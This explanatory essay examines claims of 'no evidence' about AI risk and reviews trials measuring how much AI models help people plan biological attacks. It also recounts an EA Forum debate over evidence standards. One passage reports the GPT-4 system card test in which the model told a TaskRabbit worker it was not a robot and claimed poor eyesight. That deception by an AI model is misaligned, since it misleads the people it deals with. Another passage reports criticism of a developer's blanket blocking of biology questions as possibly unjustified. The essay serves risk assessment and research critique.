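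Even willing researchers can struggle to keep up with new models. AI models started to beat biology experts on written tests in early 2025. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) describes a randomised trial that researchers ran that summer, and the post appeared the following February. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* adds that rigorous studies don't fit companies' release schedules, and recommends new trials every six months or so. It says a shortage of skilled people, especially to run operations, is a bigger obstacle than money. If a government waited for a trial of each new model, a newer one would usually be out before it saw the results.

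### The dispute on the EA Forum

A long exchange in January 2026 shows the two senses of "evidence" colliding. It took place on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* complains that many predictions of human-level AI within a few years have in common a "thorough lack of any evidence". It criticises three habits:

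- **Telling stories.** Examples are *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A writer can always give a story a different ending.
- **Building models on guesses.** Politicians in the poster's Finnish city produce optimistic or pessimistic forecasts for the same railway by changing the assumptions, and a layperson can't easily find the errors.
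- **Using evidence for one thing as evidence for another.** Progress on programming tasks, which computers can check automatically, may not carry over to other work.

Finland has a policy of keeping essential services running in unexpected crises, and the poster would happily include AI threats in it, because general preparation is cheap and useful anyway. The poster holds drastic measures aimed at AI to a higher standard, because the poster considers extinction by AI an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

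A related argument starts from a low prior, the probability someone assigns before looking at the evidence. A critic replying to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* reasoned that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance of it arriving in any particular decade is far below 1 percent. *The basic argument for AI safety* had argued that even a 1 percent chance of such a technology within a decade would call for urgent precautions, if we couldn't be confident of surviving it. The low prior would be sensible if this decade were like any other, but this decade is plainly different, because companies are now spending enormous sums on building such systems and the systems are improving quickly.

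The best reply to the January post was that keeping things as they are is also a decision. People have to choose with whatever information they have, and choosing to do nothing doesn't make the decision evidence-based. The poster answered that donors who don't spend their money on AI can still give it to causes with proven benefits.

That is a strong answer, but a proven benefit can still be smaller than an uncertain one. The commenter compared a stock that will almost certainly return 1 to 2 percent with one that will probably return between 0 and 10. Another participant objected that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, especially when it is uncertain, and suggested a rule of thumb: divide a cause's estimated value by 100 if it is ten times less certain than the alternative. The first commenter agreed that advocates of work on AI risk often fail to discount enough,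 but pointed out that the work might still be worth more than the alternative after the discount. By then they were debating how much the evidence was worth, which is a much more useful debate.

The poster defended a minimum standard of evidence by comparing AI risk with creationism, arguing that if weak evidence counts, a creationist can call the existence of life "evidence" of a designer and demand action on that basis. But rejecting creationism doesn't require a minimum standard. Biologists can give the creationist's observation the little weight it deserves, and the evidence for evolution will still outweigh it.

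Much of the dispute came from the wording. The post quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large panel of experts, which says that policymakers may have to act on "limited evidence". The poster presented this as a claim that evidence isn't needed. When the commenter objected, the poster said that distinguishing "no evidence" from "limited evidence" was splitting hairs. Elsewhere in the thread, though, the poster accepted that some rigorous studies offered "some meager evidence".

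Mowshowitz's law describes the opening claim well, but his charge of deliberate manipulation doesn't fit. The poster added a definition of "evidence" to the top of the post and defended it at length against hostile questions. The poster seems to have sincerely believed that evidence below a certain quality is worth almost nothing.

### When developers say it

For some risks, such as AI models deceiving people, the claim that there is "no evidence" is false. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, a safety report from 2023, describes a test in which the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have poor eyesight.

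Refuting the claim that there is "no evidence" of AI risk doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. One person might put the chance at 2 percent and another at 50, and both could agree that the claim was wrong.

The law applies to developers as well as their critics. A company that says it found "no evidence" that its model is dangerous has an interest in selling the model, and its finding is only as reliable as its tests. Summaries can also omit important details that the developer reported. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the OpenAI and RAND studies had concluded that chatbots "did not give users an edge", although OpenAI had measured a small one. Walsh did warn readers not to treat the findings as conclusive.

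Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows how to report a weak result so that readers can't mistake it for reassurance. It says that developers' tests don't provide strong evidence that chatbots enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and explains that this is largely because the tests reveal so little.

Developers sometimes act before they have proof. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says the company launched that model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic knew the filter would stop many legitimate users, and biologists had reason to ask what justified it. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* criticizes Anthropic for making strong claims about biological risk while showing "poor public evidence of biological competence". The difficulty of observing catastrophes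 in advance may justify acting early, but it would justify blocking chemistry or computing questions equally well, so Anthropic still has to show why biology is different.

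## Is there evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons?

There is evidence that AI helps, but how much it helps depends on the task. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. They make this comparison because a lot of dangerous information is already online. People with access to an AI model have done better than people with only the internet at answering hard biology questions and planning hypothetical attacks. The evidence that models help beginners with practical laboratory work is much weaker.

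### The two studies of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND study. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Experts in biology and security then rated the plans' feasibility on a nine-point scale.

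Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 64 percent of the time, so the result was far from statistically significant.

But with 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The published scores give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would matter when the average plan scores about 3.5.

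Mouton and colleagues concluded that chatbots at the time could not help with planning a biological attack. They said the result might also have occurred because the participants did not resemble real attackers, or because the task is so hard that everyone writes a bad plan. One of the chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so their results provide little evidence about a model without safeguards.

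OpenAI's study was larger, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each person worked alone on five research tasks, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

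### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

The gains in OpenAI's study fell short of statistical significance partly because each group had only 25 people. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

The other reason was that OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran, since researchers who run many tests will probably get some impressive results by luck. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result must meet a threshold of 0.5 percent instead of 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

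Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done that, because the whole study was about whether a chatbot makes people more accurate. He was right that this question deserved its own test. The test would have been more convincing if OpenAI had committed to it before seeing the data, and Marcus wanted a larger follow-up study with the test chosen in advance.

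Marcus also pointed out that the experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks. He compared this to five coins all coming up tails, which happens one time in 32. The comparison exaggerates the evidence, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would probably have done better on every task.

His most striking example was a task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five experts were going to reach that score anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4 helped.

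If GPT-4 really does raise the success rate from 4 percent to 16 percent, a study with 25 people in each group would miss the effect more than half of the time. A non-significant result was therefore the most likely outcome for this task whether GPT-4 quadrupled the success rate or had no effect.

OpenAI also argued that researchers designed this kind of statistical threshold mainly to avoid false alarms, but missing a real effect may be much worse when testing whether a model is dangerous. It concluded that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats, which is a fair reading of its data.

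Other people's summaries were less careful. RAND said in a press release that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be overstated, because the researchers had studied only planning. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news item about OpenAI's study, described GPT-4 as "no more risky than online search" in its headline and "barely more helpful" in its text. Only the second is consistent with the gains that OpenAI measured.

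### Larger effects on paper

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025 by asking people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

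That is a large difference, but the groups were tiny, and a better plan may still not work. In earlier work, Anthropic found that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it called "precautionary and provisional" in a statement that Epoch AI quotes.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and most did a single long problem with or without AI. The novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets.

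The study's main result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Odds compare successes with failures, so a person who gets 5 percent of questions right has odds of 5 to 95. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which multiplies the odds by about four but the share of correct answers by only about three and a half. The effect is still large, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

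Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On the one set where AI did not help, all the novices had received the key scientific paper in advance. The researchers suspect this removed the need to search the literature, which AI would have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is hard to interpret.

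A later trial found a similar benefit for experts. Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a 33-participant trial in which biologists with doctorates planned for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully workable.

### A trial in a real laboratory

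*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial from which METR and GovAI drew their lessons. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that modelled misusable skills. About half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

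The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was how many people finished a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, greatly overestimating both how well beginners would do on their own and how much AI would help them.

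So few people finished that the trial could not distinguish a moderate benefit from none. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only about a 36 percent chance of getting a significant result. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and then learned only that the result was not significant, should still put the chance of a doubling at about 40 percent.

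The other results mostly favour AI, though weakly. On four of the five tasks, more people succeeded with AI than without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the effect has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the model is right. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but a fourfold gain is very unlikely.

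### Why do paper and laboratory results differ?

Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and use the right technical terms, but beginners often don't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, the models gave clear step-by-step instructions for some work, but often got the details wrong on a task that required precise analysis. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

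Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI users found the models less helpful by the end of the trial than they had in the second week, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

A practical project also requires every step to work, which can hide an improvement in one of them. Suppose AI raises the share of beginners with a correct plan from 20 to 60 percent, but only one in ten of them has the manual skill to carry it out. The share who finish would rise from 2 to 6 percent. In a trial with 75 people in each group, one or two would finish without AI and four or five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI can therefore greatly improve people's plans even when a laboratory trial shows no clear effect.

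Neither kind of study settles what a determined group could do today. The laboratory participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. But Active Site also gave participants an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which is help an attacker would not have.

### The case for scepticism

*Propaganda or Science?*, a 2023 LessWrong post, checked each citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued against openly releasing the most capable models. It objected that the citations looked like strong evidence but did not support the paper's conclusion.

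The objection was reasonable at the time, because some early work had no comparison group. In 2023 Soice and colleagues had small groups of students without scientific training ask chatbots for help with planning an attack, and concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody had checked how students would do with only the internet.

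Peppin and colleagues also argued that finding information is an early step towards an attack, and that an attacker would still need materials, specialist skills and a laboratory. They knew of no study linking better access to information with success at the later stages, and asked for research on the whole process. Active Site's trial has since provided a small part of that research.

Peppin and colleagues were less careful in summarizing the existing research. They wrote that every study comparing AI with the internet had found a non-significant increase in risk. But RAND's teams did slightly worse with chatbots, and Anthropic had not fully reported whether the "minor uplift" it found for an earlier model was significant. They then concluded that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk, but the studies were too small to establish that.

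Nearly two years after its first study, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which reached the opposite conclusion. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 and judged the answers accurate enough to guide a motivated person through difficult laboratory work. They also argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill supposedly learned only from experience or a teacher. One of their examples was a Norwegian ultranationalist who had successfully carried out complex chemistry.

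The laboratory trial gives them some support, because more than half of the beginners without AI succeeded at a task that the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. But very few people finished the core sequence, even with newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned. Good answers from a chatbot also don't show that its user would do better than someone with a search engine. Showing that requires a comparison group, as the sceptics said in 2023.

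The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that key evidence about attackers and their technical difficulties is confidential, and that testing is often prohibited because biological weapons are so dangerous. A lack of published proof is therefore less reassuring here than it would be for an ordinary product. The secrecy also gives outsiders good reason to distrust alarming claims they cannot check.

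### Which denials does the law catch?

The Law of No Evidence applies to the blanket statement that there is no evidence AI helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI's results already counted as weak evidence in January 2024. Since Zhang and colleagues published their results, the statement has been hard to defend even in the formal sense, at least for the knowledge and planning involved. When challenged, someone who makes it may retreat to the much narrower claim that nobody has shown a beginner making a weapon with AI's help.

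RAND's press release did not use the phrase "no evidence", so the law's wording does not cover it, but it made the worse mistake of presenting a failure to find a difference as a finding that there was none. A US government commission on biotechnology, quoted by Peppin and colleagues, also said in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. The commission did give a reason, that the models offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet, but it is weak because a model can help people find, understand and correct information even if every fact is already online.

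The law should not apply to OpenAI's statement that it found "no evidence" that GPT-4 saved people time. OpenAI used the phrase Mowshowitz objects to, but it did so to report one measurement from a study whose size and limits it had described. The statement would have been more helpful if OpenAI had added how large a time saving had to be for the study to detect it.

The law also doesn't apply to Walsh's statement in March 2024 that there had been no reported cases of biological misuse involving AI. Walsh named the kind of evidence that was missing and added that its absence made the threat hard to assess directly. Peppin and colleagues' remark that no study had traced the effect of AI beyond access to information is similarly acceptable, because it shows researchers what to study next.

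A harder case from the same review is its claim that popular concerns about AI and biological risk are "not supported by the available scientific evidence". On its own, this could easily be read to mean that the concerns are false. The sentence claims too much, but readers can correct for that because Peppin and colleagues list the studies they relied on, admit that the studies were small and recommend better ones.
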